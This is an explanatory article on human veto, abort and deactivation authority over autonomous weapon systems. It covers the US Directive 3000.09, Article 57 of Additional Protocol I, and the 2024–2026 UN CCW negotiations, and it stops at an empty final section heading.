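# Human veto and abort authority over autonomous weapon systems

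## What it means to veto or abort an autonomous attack

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, classes a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has activated it. Most writers use a similar definition. Human veto and abort authority is a person's power to stop such a weapon. A veto prevents an attack before the weapon is on its way, while an abort ends an attack that has already begun.

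Weapons that can finish an attack by themselves have existed since at least the Second World War. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, begins its history with the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo used from May 1943 that homed in on the sound of German submarines. By the 1980s, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems had automatic modes for raids too large for their crews to handle. Fido's users still chose which submarine to attack, but in these automatic modes the machine also chooses the targets. A human veto is needed mainly to stop attacks on badly chosen targets.

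Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* identifies three purposes for human control over weapons. It should act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not end in an attack on civilians, keep someone accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. A stop button serves the first most directly. Whether it serves the other two depends on what the operator knew when they let an attack go ahead.

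### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one attack on one target, from selection to impact or cancellation. It forms part of a longer run of steps that soldiers call the kill chain, or the "detect-to-engage" sequence. Take a warship that defends itself against an incoming missile:

1. **Detect.** The ship's radar picks up an object. A person can do little at this step except narrow the area the system watches, or switch it off.
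2. **Identify.** Software compares the object with the kinds of target it knows and gives it a label. An operator with other information, such as an airliner's flight plan, can correct the label.
3. **Select.** The system singles the object out for attack and ranks it against others. The engagement begins here, and an operator can strike the object off the list.
4. **Permit.** Someone allows the attack, or a rule that someone set earlier allows it. This is the natural place for a veto.
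5. **Release.** The interceptor leaves its launcher, and the chance to veto goes with it.
6. **Fly.** A person can still abort, provided the interceptor can receive an order and do something about it.
7. **Strike.** Nothing remains to stop.

The point of no return is the last moment when a stop order can change the outcome. It always comes before the strike, sometimes well before, because the order takes time to reach the weapon and the weapon takes time to respond.

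Not every weapon follows the steps in this order. A loitering munition, which flies over an area looking for something to hit, is launched before it detects, identifies and selects a target. Whoever launches it gives permission in advance and in general terms. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes the core problem with autonomous weapons as the user not knowing or choosing the exact target, time or place, because the surroundings trigger the attack. Refusing a particular target is then a veto decision that has to be made while the weapon is in the air, with all the practical difficulties of an abort. Designers can leave room for that decision. Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive, according to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons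 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a pilot chooses the target aircraft for the AIM-9, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile that first saw combat in 1958, and the missile homes in on it. The Israeli Harpy drone, by contrast, has been able to find, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it autonomous under the American definition, according to Just Security.

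An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and step in to end an engagement. Aegis in its automatic mode, for example, can select and engage targets once activated, but its crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace. Such a weapon is still autonomous because it will select and engage targets unless the operator intervenes.

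CNAS distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by what the human does first. A person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target before activating the weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target itself after a person activates it.

The test is harder to apply when the target is a group. Under the directive, a specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks, but "tanks of this model" is a class and does not qualify. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that the commander's original choice still covers what they hit. The decision to attack one group of vehicles has become more like a standing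 permission, and nobody has made a new decision that would give a person the chance to object.

### Consent and veto

Some autonomous weapon systems attack only if a person consents, an arrangement usually called "human in the loop." Others attack unless a person vetoes the attack, which is usually called "human on the loop." These terms obscure what matters, which is the default action the system takes when no human order arrives in time. A system that requires consent holds fire, while a system subject to veto attacks.

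Suppose a system proposes ten targets in a minute and its operator can properly examine only six. If the system needs consent to attack, it won't attack the other four in that minute, but if it needs only the absence of a veto, it will attack them even though nobody has examined them. A dead radio link, a frozen screen or a distracted operator has the same effect as a shortage of time, because in each case the system receives no response.

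Holding fire is sometimes the more dangerous default. If the ten targets are missiles heading for a crowded ship, the four that survive may kill the crew. This is the military argument for veto arrangements. It is a good argument for defence against missiles and shells, but a much weaker one for a weapon that searches for vehicles or people.

The same hardware can often run either way. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that once an Altius has found a potential target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. In practice, the drone reportedly waits for consent. Britain modified its Brimstone missile to get the same result. An earlier version worked only in an autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement for the Afghanistan campaign, according to Amoroso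 and Tamburrini. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that would let a person select the target by laser.

Consent is a weak safeguard if the operator approves attacks without thinking. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in which the US delegation observed that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the machine's suggestions exercises little judgement, if any. The paper separates direct control, such as whether an operator can override the machine, from indirect control, meaning the trust earned through design and testing. Consent and veto are both forms of direct control. The US warning applies to both and gives no reason to prefer a veto, because an operator who approves without thinking would probably also let a veto window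 run out without thinking.

### Levels of human control

Long before the debate about autonomous weapons, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank divided automation into ten levels, starting with a human who does everything by hand. As *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* restates the scale, a computer at level six carries out its decision unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

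Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. In a book chapter, *Staying in the loop* (2016), he adapted this line of research to weapons and reduced the levels to five. He then judged each level in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). Amoroso and Tamburrini later restated the five levels, reworded the last two, and reached a more permissive conclusion.

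| Level, as Amoroso and Tamburrini restate it | Sharkey's verdict | Amoroso and Tamburrini's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| L1. A human selects the target and starts the attack | The ideal | Default rule |
| L2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates | Default rule |
| L3. A program selects the target and a human must approve | Unacceptable | Possible exception, for targets that people fixed during planning or for places without civilians |
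| L4. A program selects and engages; a supervising human can override it and abort | Unacceptable (in his version the human has only a restricted time to veto) | Possible exception, for purely defensive systems |
| L5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals set beforehand, with no further human part | Unacceptable | Incompatible with meaningful human control, unless limits of time and space are so tight that people in effect chose the targets |

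Amoroso and Tamburrini call their changes slight, but the change at level four matters. Their definition describes a supervisor with the power to abort and omits the time limit, on which Sharkey's objection to that level largely rests. He argues that a short veto window leaves no room for doubt and strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He also argues that letting an attack go ahead unless someone intervenes undermines the presumptions by which the law of war protects civilians.

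The paper acknowledges in a footnote that defence against sudden or massed attacks may need a response faster than any human can react. Its examples of acceptable level-four systems are the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, all of which shoot down incoming rockets, shells or missiles. Supervisors of these systems may have among the least time to intervene, so the case for accepting them has to rest mostly on what they shoot at and what they protect. That case may well be sound, but the label "level four" does not prove that a person could have stopped a given shot.

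A level also describes a weapon in only one mode of use, and often only one of its functions. Firlej and Taeihagh note that a South Korean sentry gun built by Samsung uses motion detectors to find targets autonomously, but its trigger is not autonomous. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the gun reportedly has a fully autonomous mode, which nobody seems to have switched on. Who can stop the gun therefore depends on its setting as well as its model.

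### Four kinds of stop

People use "stop" for at least four different orders, and a weapon that can carry out one of them may be unable to carry out the others.

A **veto** comes before release. Little is lost, because nothing has left the launcher, but the veto may apply only to that engagement. Unless the system keeps a record of the refusal, it can propose the same object as a target again a few seconds later.

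An **abort** ends an engagement that is under way. Before the weapon is released, a command to the launcher may be enough. After release, the weapon itself must be able to receive the order and carry it out, so an operator cannot abort a launched missile that has no receiver.

**Suspension** pauses one engagement until someone makes a new decision. The US directive includes a version of this, requiring a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended to either end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A pause needs a rule for what happens if no input comes. Without one, nobody can say whether the order to suspend has prevented the attack or only delayed it.

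**Deactivation** shuts down the whole system. The Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI include the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Boulanin and colleagues separate deactivation from supervision, grouping it with limits on how a weapon may operate, such as its permitted targets and area, and placing a user's power to intervene under human–machine interaction. Deactivation is the bluntest of the four. It leaves a ship or base without the system's protection, and switching off a launcher does not by itself stop a missile already in flight. A crew with no other way to stop an attack must give up its own protection to spare one doubtful target, which is a strong reason to hesitate.

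### What a working veto needs

Sharkey ends his guidelines by listing what a commander or operator should have: full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned, active mental engagement, enough time to deliberate, and a means to suspend or abort the attack quickly. For stopping an attack, this list reduces to three conditions, and military organisation adds a fourth. A person can veto an attack in practice only if all four are met.

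The first is **time**. The person must be able to notice the problem, decide and give the order before the point of no return. The American definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a system whose stop button nobody could press in time does not meet it.

The person also needs to know what the weapon is about to attack, why, and what has changed since the mission was planned. Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to receive this information in a form they can understand. For fast defensive systems, they suggest a display that colours incoming objects by their degree of resemblance to known projectiles.

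A veto also requires a **working command path** from the operator to the weapon. The LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon developed in the years after the 1991 Gulf War, was designed to search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but defence officials never fielded it because they judged the risk of unintended attacks too high. According to CNAS, a data link could have solved the problem but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. Russia made the opposite choice with its V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence reported in use in February 2025. The drone can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly select and engage targets there, so an operator who saw it choose the wrong target would have no way to send an abort command.

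The last condition is **authority**. In an armed force, commanders and operators are different people with different powers, though Sharkey writes of "a commander or operator" as if either would do. Engagement authority, the power to permit or forbid an engagement, belongs to a named post in the chain of command, and the person watching the screen may not hold it. An operator who has seen the error and has a working link and seconds to spare can still miss the chance to stop the attack while asking a superior for permission.

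## Deciding what a human must be able to stop: the law of war and the UN talks

Since 1977, international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, has included a duty to stop certain attacks. It appears in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as hospitals do, or that the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Cancelling can mean a veto or an abort, depending on whether the weapon is already on its way.

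An attack in this legal sense can include more than one engagement. If a commander sends 20 drones against a vehicle depot, for example, that is probably a single attack. Cancelling it therefore means stopping as many as 20 engagements, and a stop order that reaches only 15 of the drones leaves the other five still attacking.

The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and interprets this body of law, concluded in a 2005 study that custom binds all states to a similar but softer rule. That rule requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

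### Must someone be able to recall the weapon?

Read strictly, the duty to cancel an attack rules out weapons that nobody can recall. Article 57 requires only feasible steps when verifying targets and choosing weapons, but it puts no such limit on the duty to cancel. A commander who launches a weapon that cannot be stopped is unable to comply if a bus full of civilians then pulls up beside the target. It would be strange if commanders could escape the duty by choosing a weapon that makes it impossible to perform.

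This reading is too broad, because it would also ban bullets, artillery shells and unguided bombs, which nobody can recall. States that joined the protocol kept all three in their arsenals and did not treat Article 57(2)(b) as a ban on them.

A narrower reading is that the duty binds only people who are able to act. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. A gunner cannot stop a shell that has left the barrel, and a drone operator who needs a colonel's permission to abort may lack the authority. This reading fits the way armed forces behave and is consistent with the less strict customary rule.

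Taken alone, however, it rewards ignorance, because facts can become apparent only to someone who is looking. A force that built a weapon with no camera feed or data link would never learn that it should cancel an attack, and nobody would be able to cancel it anyway.

The rest of Article 57 closes most of this gap. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall therefore needs good grounds for thinking that the facts will not change before it strikes. This is usually easy to establish for a shell that lands within, say, a minute, but much harder for a weapon that searches a district for, say, two hours, because in that time residents can come home, ambulances can arrive and soldiers can surrender.

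The narrower reading is therefore more convincing, but it still requires the power to recall a weapon in some cases. The longer the weapon is active and the busier the area, the stronger the legal case for being able to stop it. Anyone judging a planned mission can compare how long the commander's information will stay reliable with how long the weapon will stay active. If the weapon will stay active for longer, either someone needs to be able to stop it or the mission needs to be shorter.

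### The deactivation clause from draft to draft

For 12 years, states have discussed under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) whether autonomous weapons need more specific rules. The CCW restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. A group of governmental experts (GGE) does the detailed work. Both the group and the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text.

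From 2024 to 2026 the group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of talks. In the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), paragraph 7D of Box III says that states should ensure that lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain mechanisms by which they destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

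Whether people must be able to switch a weapon off themselves depends on how "and/or" is read. "And" would require every weapon to have an off switch that people can use as well as an automatic one, while "or" would allow a timer alone. A drone that nobody can contact would then comply if it disabled itself after an hour, much like a landmine that destroys itself after a set period. A timer limits the total harm a stray weapon can do, but it would not stop the drone from attacking a bus that it mistakes for a troop carrier in its first ten minutes.

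The clause is also loose because "should" introduces the list it belongs to and because it doesn't define "timely". For an engagement already under way, "timely" would have to mean before the point of no return. Deactivation also applies to the whole weapon, so a system could satisfy the clause without giving anyone a way to refuse or abort one engagement while letting the others continue.

Two other measures in the list reduce how much a human has to stop. Paragraph 7C would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. Paragraph 7B covers limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A cap on engagements works like a scheduled veto, because after three attacks, for example, the weapon has to wait until someone authorises more. The chair's suggestions for the final session, which opened on 31 August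 2026, dropped the reference to the number of engagements. Several participants, including Egypt, Ireland, Nigeria, Norway, Portugal and the ICRC, wanted it restored, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript of one afternoon's debate.

Campaigners also wanted to protect the deactivation measure itself. In a statement to the group on 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), they counted it among the elements that states should keep. The list it belongs to changed its number with almost every draft, which makes the clause hard to follow:

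| Text | Where the list of measures is | The deactivation measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Box III, paragraph 7 | 7D: timely deactivation "and/or" an automatic mechanism |
| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Paragraph 36 | An ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, in Human Rights Watch's summary |
| Chair's suggestions for the final session | Paragraph 38 | Apparently 38D |
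| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | Paragraph 37 | Absent from the changes that the chair listed |
| Final report, 4 September 2026 | Apparently paragraph 36 | Uncertain |

States disagreed about how binding the list should be. Israel wanted to present the measures as practical tools that states can use where appropriate, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Pakistan preferred mandatory wording but could accept an opening that left the question unsettled, as the chair's text roughly did. The ICRC argued that every measure was necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. It added that two of them, apparently including deactivation, required only that a user be able to act. If so, an operator who could deactivate the weapon but chose not to would still have met the measure.

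The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. It is unclear from the participants' own accounts whether the report still includes the deactivation measure. According to a second UN transcript, the chair did not mention deactivation when he presented the main changes in the revised draft the day before the adoption. He did split one of the measures in two, which would have moved the measure on mission parameters from C to D and deactivation from D to E. In a UN transcript from the last day, Turkey refers to mission parameters as paragraph 36D, so most of the list was evidently intact then.

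Austria, by contrast, complained the following week that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also said that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The clause may well have survived, but citing it as agreed language would be premature without checking what follows paragraph 36D in the report.

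### Acting on human judgement "throughout the operation of the system"

The September debate also covered when people need to be able to act on their judgement. Ireland proposed that they keep this ability "throughout the operation of the system". Taken literally, that would give someone the power to abort at any moment until the weapon strikes.

Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It also thought the proposal unworkable, giving the example of air defence, where threats can arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to think the situation through and intervene meaningfully in that time.

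Norway replied to Singapore that it did not read the Irish wording as a demand for constant direct control. In its view, if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. Norway wanted to add that changing circumstances can make a new assessment necessary. It based this on the duty of constant care in Article 57, and argued that a decision made before activation is sometimes, but not always, enough.

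Singapore has a good argument about single interceptions. The right to decide is worth little without time for a useful decision, and the time available has to be worked out for each system. But a battery can operate for days, and incoming missiles take up only a small part of that time. Between raids, its crew can narrow the sector it covers, take it out of automatic mode when an airliner approaches, or switch it off. Norway's reading would preserve these powers, and it does not depend on anyone being able to veto an interception in its last seconds.

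The ICRC maintained that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Humans must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC presented this as existing law, and several states had made the same point that morning. A commander can exercise much of this control before launch by choosing a small area, a short mission and targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, so a means of stopping the weapon is one form of control among several. But the ICRC also treated the whole list of measures as a minimum, so in its view a commander who chose a small search area would still need a way to stop the weapon.

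Israel went further in allowing early control, arguing that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously afterwards. It had serious concerns about the Irish proposal, and it even opposed wording that might require a human to determine, for each use, that the weapon would comply with the law. It wanted the text to specify the lawful outcome and leave the decision-making process to states.

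Britain and Canada took positions in between. Britain regarded human mechanisms as only part of a larger set of controls on the weapon and on where and how a force uses it, but it considered human judgement essential. It cited Article 57 for the idea that people judge the expected effects and military advantage, then apply those judgements through "measures of control". Canada described direct or indirect action before or during an attack, with people deciding how much control the context requires. Both positions allow an abort function without requiring one.

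The chair's draft allowed direct or indirect control provided that people determined that the weapon's use would comply with the law. Pakistan worried that a state could make this determination in good faith beforehand and so meet its duty, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander can take every care before launching a drone with no radio link and still have no capacity to stop it. Many of the other differences were about drafting, but this one could decide whether a force has to fit a radio link.

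States disagreed even about the order of the words. The chair changed "human judgement and control" in the December text to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the older phrase suggested continuing human control over the weapon. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" in front of it could be read to mean that a machine can control itself. The new order seems to have been kept, since Turkey used it on the last day when it put on record its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

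### Which weapons a stop rule should cover

A duty to be able to stop autonomous weapons also needs a definition of them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes and analyses paragraph 25 of the final report, which defines them as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without intervention by its operator. The definition depends on capability, so adding a veto button does not exclude a weapon that could also attack without anyone touching the button.

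Before the report's adoption, the chair recorded that the group made the same distinction as the US directive between a specific group of targets and a class of targets. A system that chooses what to attack from within a class falls under the definition.

*EJIL: Talk!* points out that the components need not form a fixed unit. In a networked system, the sensor that finds the target, the software that checks it and the launcher that fires may change with the circumstances. That complicates any duty to deactivate "the weapon", because after one launcher is switched off, the rest of the network may still pass the same target to another. Whoever sets up the system therefore has to decide in advance whether a stop order applies to the launcher, the target or the whole network.

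In a 2022 working paper for the GGE, China listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons. One is "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can end the weapon's operation once it has begun. The other four are lethality, the absence of human control throughout the task, indiscriminate killing, and an ability to learn and develop beyond what people expected. China described acceptable weapons as ones that humans can suspend at any time.

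This seems to give the power to abort more weight than the chair's drafts did, but the effect depends on whether a weapon must have all five features to be prohibited. If it must, the proposal would prohibit almost nothing new, since a weapon that kills indiscriminately is already unlawful. If impossibility of termination were enough on its own, the prohibition would cover drones such as Russia's V2U whenever they hunt for targets beyond the range of radio control. It would also need a time limit for termination, because an operator who can end a mission only after, say, ten minutes can still terminate it, but not in time to save most targets.

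Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule, a human chooses each target. States would agree internationally on exceptions, according to what the weapon attacks, where and how, so the required level of control could differ between weapons. The strict default is a precaution, because people cannot reliably predict how these systems will behave in a disorderly environment. Anyone who wants less human control should therefore have to make the case for it.

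Under this scheme, Singapore's example would support an exception for air defence without affecting the rule for other weapons. This is an advantage over the September negotiations, in which states were looking for one sentence that would suit both missile defence and an attacking drone. Agreeing on the exceptions would be difficult. A government could stretch "purely defensive" to cover much of its arsenal, and states that cannot agree on a general rule may do no better with a list of exceptions to it. A single armed force could still adopt the same structure for itself, by requiring consent by default and writing down each exception with its reason.

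### The November 2026 Review Conference

The GGE's report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the agreed elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. The chair explained both recommendations at a preparatory meeting the week after the report's adoption. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows that the main positions had changed little. Austria argued that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Russia considered human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it took, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China welcomed the report and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

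Two proposals for negotiating a treaty followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee, then suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

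The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank over the last night. The proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and then simply an instrument. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold openly favours a treaty and presents the result as a victory for Russia and the United States.

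Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the GGE's mandate covers 2027 and 2028, and that states postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is done. The Swiss foreign ministry called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, but a majority was not enough under the consensus rule.

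The mandate also leaves open what the instrument will contain, including whether someone must be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon, and how quickly. Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block agreement on these questions. Unless states conclude a treaty outside the CCW, as Løvold urges, the main treaty rule on stopping an attack will remain Article 57(2)(b), which binds only the states that have accepted it.

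## Writing the power to stop into national rules

While the CCW talks continue, armed forces write their own rules about stopping autonomous weapons. The main American one is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The newer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses such weapons. It is policy rather than law, so the department can change it without Congress's approval. It does not cover mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides manually.

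### What the directive requires

The best-known clause, paragraph 1.2.a, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate". Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the UN described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack and a drone unit working near a town need different procedures, but the wording alone rules out hardly any weapon. Whoever approves a weapon has to decide what is appropriate for it, and would do well to record that decision.

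The clause does not require a human to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, and then take no further part. The directive also does not require every autonomous weapon to have a veto or abort function. It allows fully autonomous offensive weapons if senior officials approve them. According to *Just Security*, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise such weapons, but this may well describe current practice rather than a rule in the directive.

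Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) is more concrete. It requires a weapon that cannot keep within its intended limits to end the engagement or obtain an operator's input. Suppose a commander gives a drone 40 minutes and a square five kilometres wide, and the truck it is chasing drives out of the square. The drone must break off or get its operator's input. Because the drone detects the boundary, this kind of stop can work without a radio link. It would not prevent an attack on an ambulance in the middle of the square that the drone mistakes for a truck.

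The directive does not guarantee even this much. Testing, training and doctrine have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave this way, whereas the 2012 version said that they "will ensure" it. The newer wording is more realistic, because no test programme can ensure this, but somebody now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

Paragraph 1.2.a(3) requires controls that trained operators can easily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The 2023 version adds that the controls might show which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. This matters for a veto because the operator needs to know whether the system will fire or hold if they do nothing. The deactivation requirement doesn't ensure that an operator can stop a particular engagement in time,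 because a clear procedure can still take two minutes and "system functions" need not include that engagement.

The department's "governable" principle, in paragraph 1.2.f(5), concerns deactivating systems that show unintended behaviour. It applies to AI capabilities, so an older autonomous weapon that follows fixed rules may fall outside it. It also doesn't cover a weapon that is behaving as its designers intended, which a commander may still need to stop. If an ambulance pulls up beside a lawful target while the weapon is flying towards it, for example, the law of war may require the commander to cancel the attack, and an abort function designed only for malfunctions might not help.

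The strongest wording on stopping is in the glossary's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that the operator be able to end engagements in time even "in the event of a weapon system failure". The glossary's definition of failure includes coding errors, jamming and degraded communications. A weapon that can receive an abort order only over a single radio link therefore arguably does not qualify as operator-supervised, because its operator cannot stop it when that link fails. A ship's gun connected by cable to the operator's console qualifies much more easily.

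The glossary has no separate entry for "unacceptable", but under its entry on unintended engagements, whether collateral damage is unacceptable depends on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The deadline for a stop order can therefore change between missions, even if the weapon stays the same.

### Which weapons skip senior review

No clause requires an operator to supervise an autonomous weapon, but supervision can exempt the weapon from senior review. Without an exemption, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they verify, among other things, that the design includes the function that ends an engagement or obtains operator input. Before fielding, they verify that tests have shown the department can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

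The directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by targeting objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against objects.

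The exemption for weapons that defend crews and bases depends on the supervisor's ability to end an engagement in time, but supervisors have the least time to act with these weapons. The three officials do not check whether the supervisor can do it. Testing and legal review still apply, and the department's acquisition rules must require a written determination that the exemption fits. Anyone evaluating such a weapon should ask for that determination and check whether it includes a measured stopping time.

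The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify, because firing by default cannot save a crew when nobody is on board. If an uncrewed boat's gun wrongly holds fire, the navy loses a boat, but if it fires on a fishing vessel misidentified as an attacker, people may die.

The 2012 directive did not include this exemption and covered only the defence of manned installations and the onboard defence of manned platforms. The 2023 version also added networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects. A stop order may then have to pass through more equipment to reach the launcher.

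A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. That list does not include new data links or operator displays, although either could delay a stop order. The directive's testing rules are meant to ensure that later changes do not degrade "critical safety features", so listing the abort function as one would help protect it.

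In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the design requirements in paragraph 1.2.a, so a weapon that skips the review still needs the function that ends an engagement or obtains input. The 2012 version barred any waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that bar, but another paragraph still requires the armed services to ensure that legal reviews take place. Congress included a provision on autonomous weapons waivers in the fiscal 2026 defence act, and the Institute for Law & AI counts it among the act's notable AI measures.

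### The lost-link clause that disappeared

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) included a rule for lost communications that the 2023 version leaves out. The rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones. If communications degraded or failed, the system was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

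This rule prevented new attacks but did not stop those already under way. If a drone lost its link while flying towards a target its operator had chosen, it could still strike that target, and nobody could abort the attack. Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, had a similar ability. Their operators picked the final targets on screen, according to *Just Security*, but the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the pilot's signal.

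The rule was one of the conditions for skipping senior review, not an absolute ban, so the department could still ask senior officials to approve a drone that did not meet it. The 2023 version probably has the same effect. A drone that is meant to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

The old clause was easier to test, though, because engineers could cut the link and watch whether the drone attacked anything new. Compliance with the 2023 text depends on how the designers "intended" the weapon to function, which is harder to observe.

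Another change made the directive stricter. In 2012, a weapon that could not complete an engagement within the intended time had to end it or "seek" more human input. The 2023 version adds geographic and other limits, and replaces "seek" with "obtain". A drone with a dead radio can seek input but not obtain it, so it now has to end the engagement once it passes its limits. Until then, the directive does not require it to stop just because it has lost contact. A government drafting its own rules could combine the two versions by banning new targets after a lost link and requiring the weapon to obtain human input before exceeding any limit.

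The 2023 text may be out of date. In 2026 a presidential memorandum instructed the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That period was still running when *Just Security* discussed it in July, so it must have ended by late October. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so it is worth checking the department's website before relying on a particular paragraph. *Just Security* called for tighter definitions of target groups and clearer treatment of AI that plans and carries out several steps of an attack, but neither change would specify how quickly a stop order must take effect.

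### What the fiscal 2027 defence bill would add

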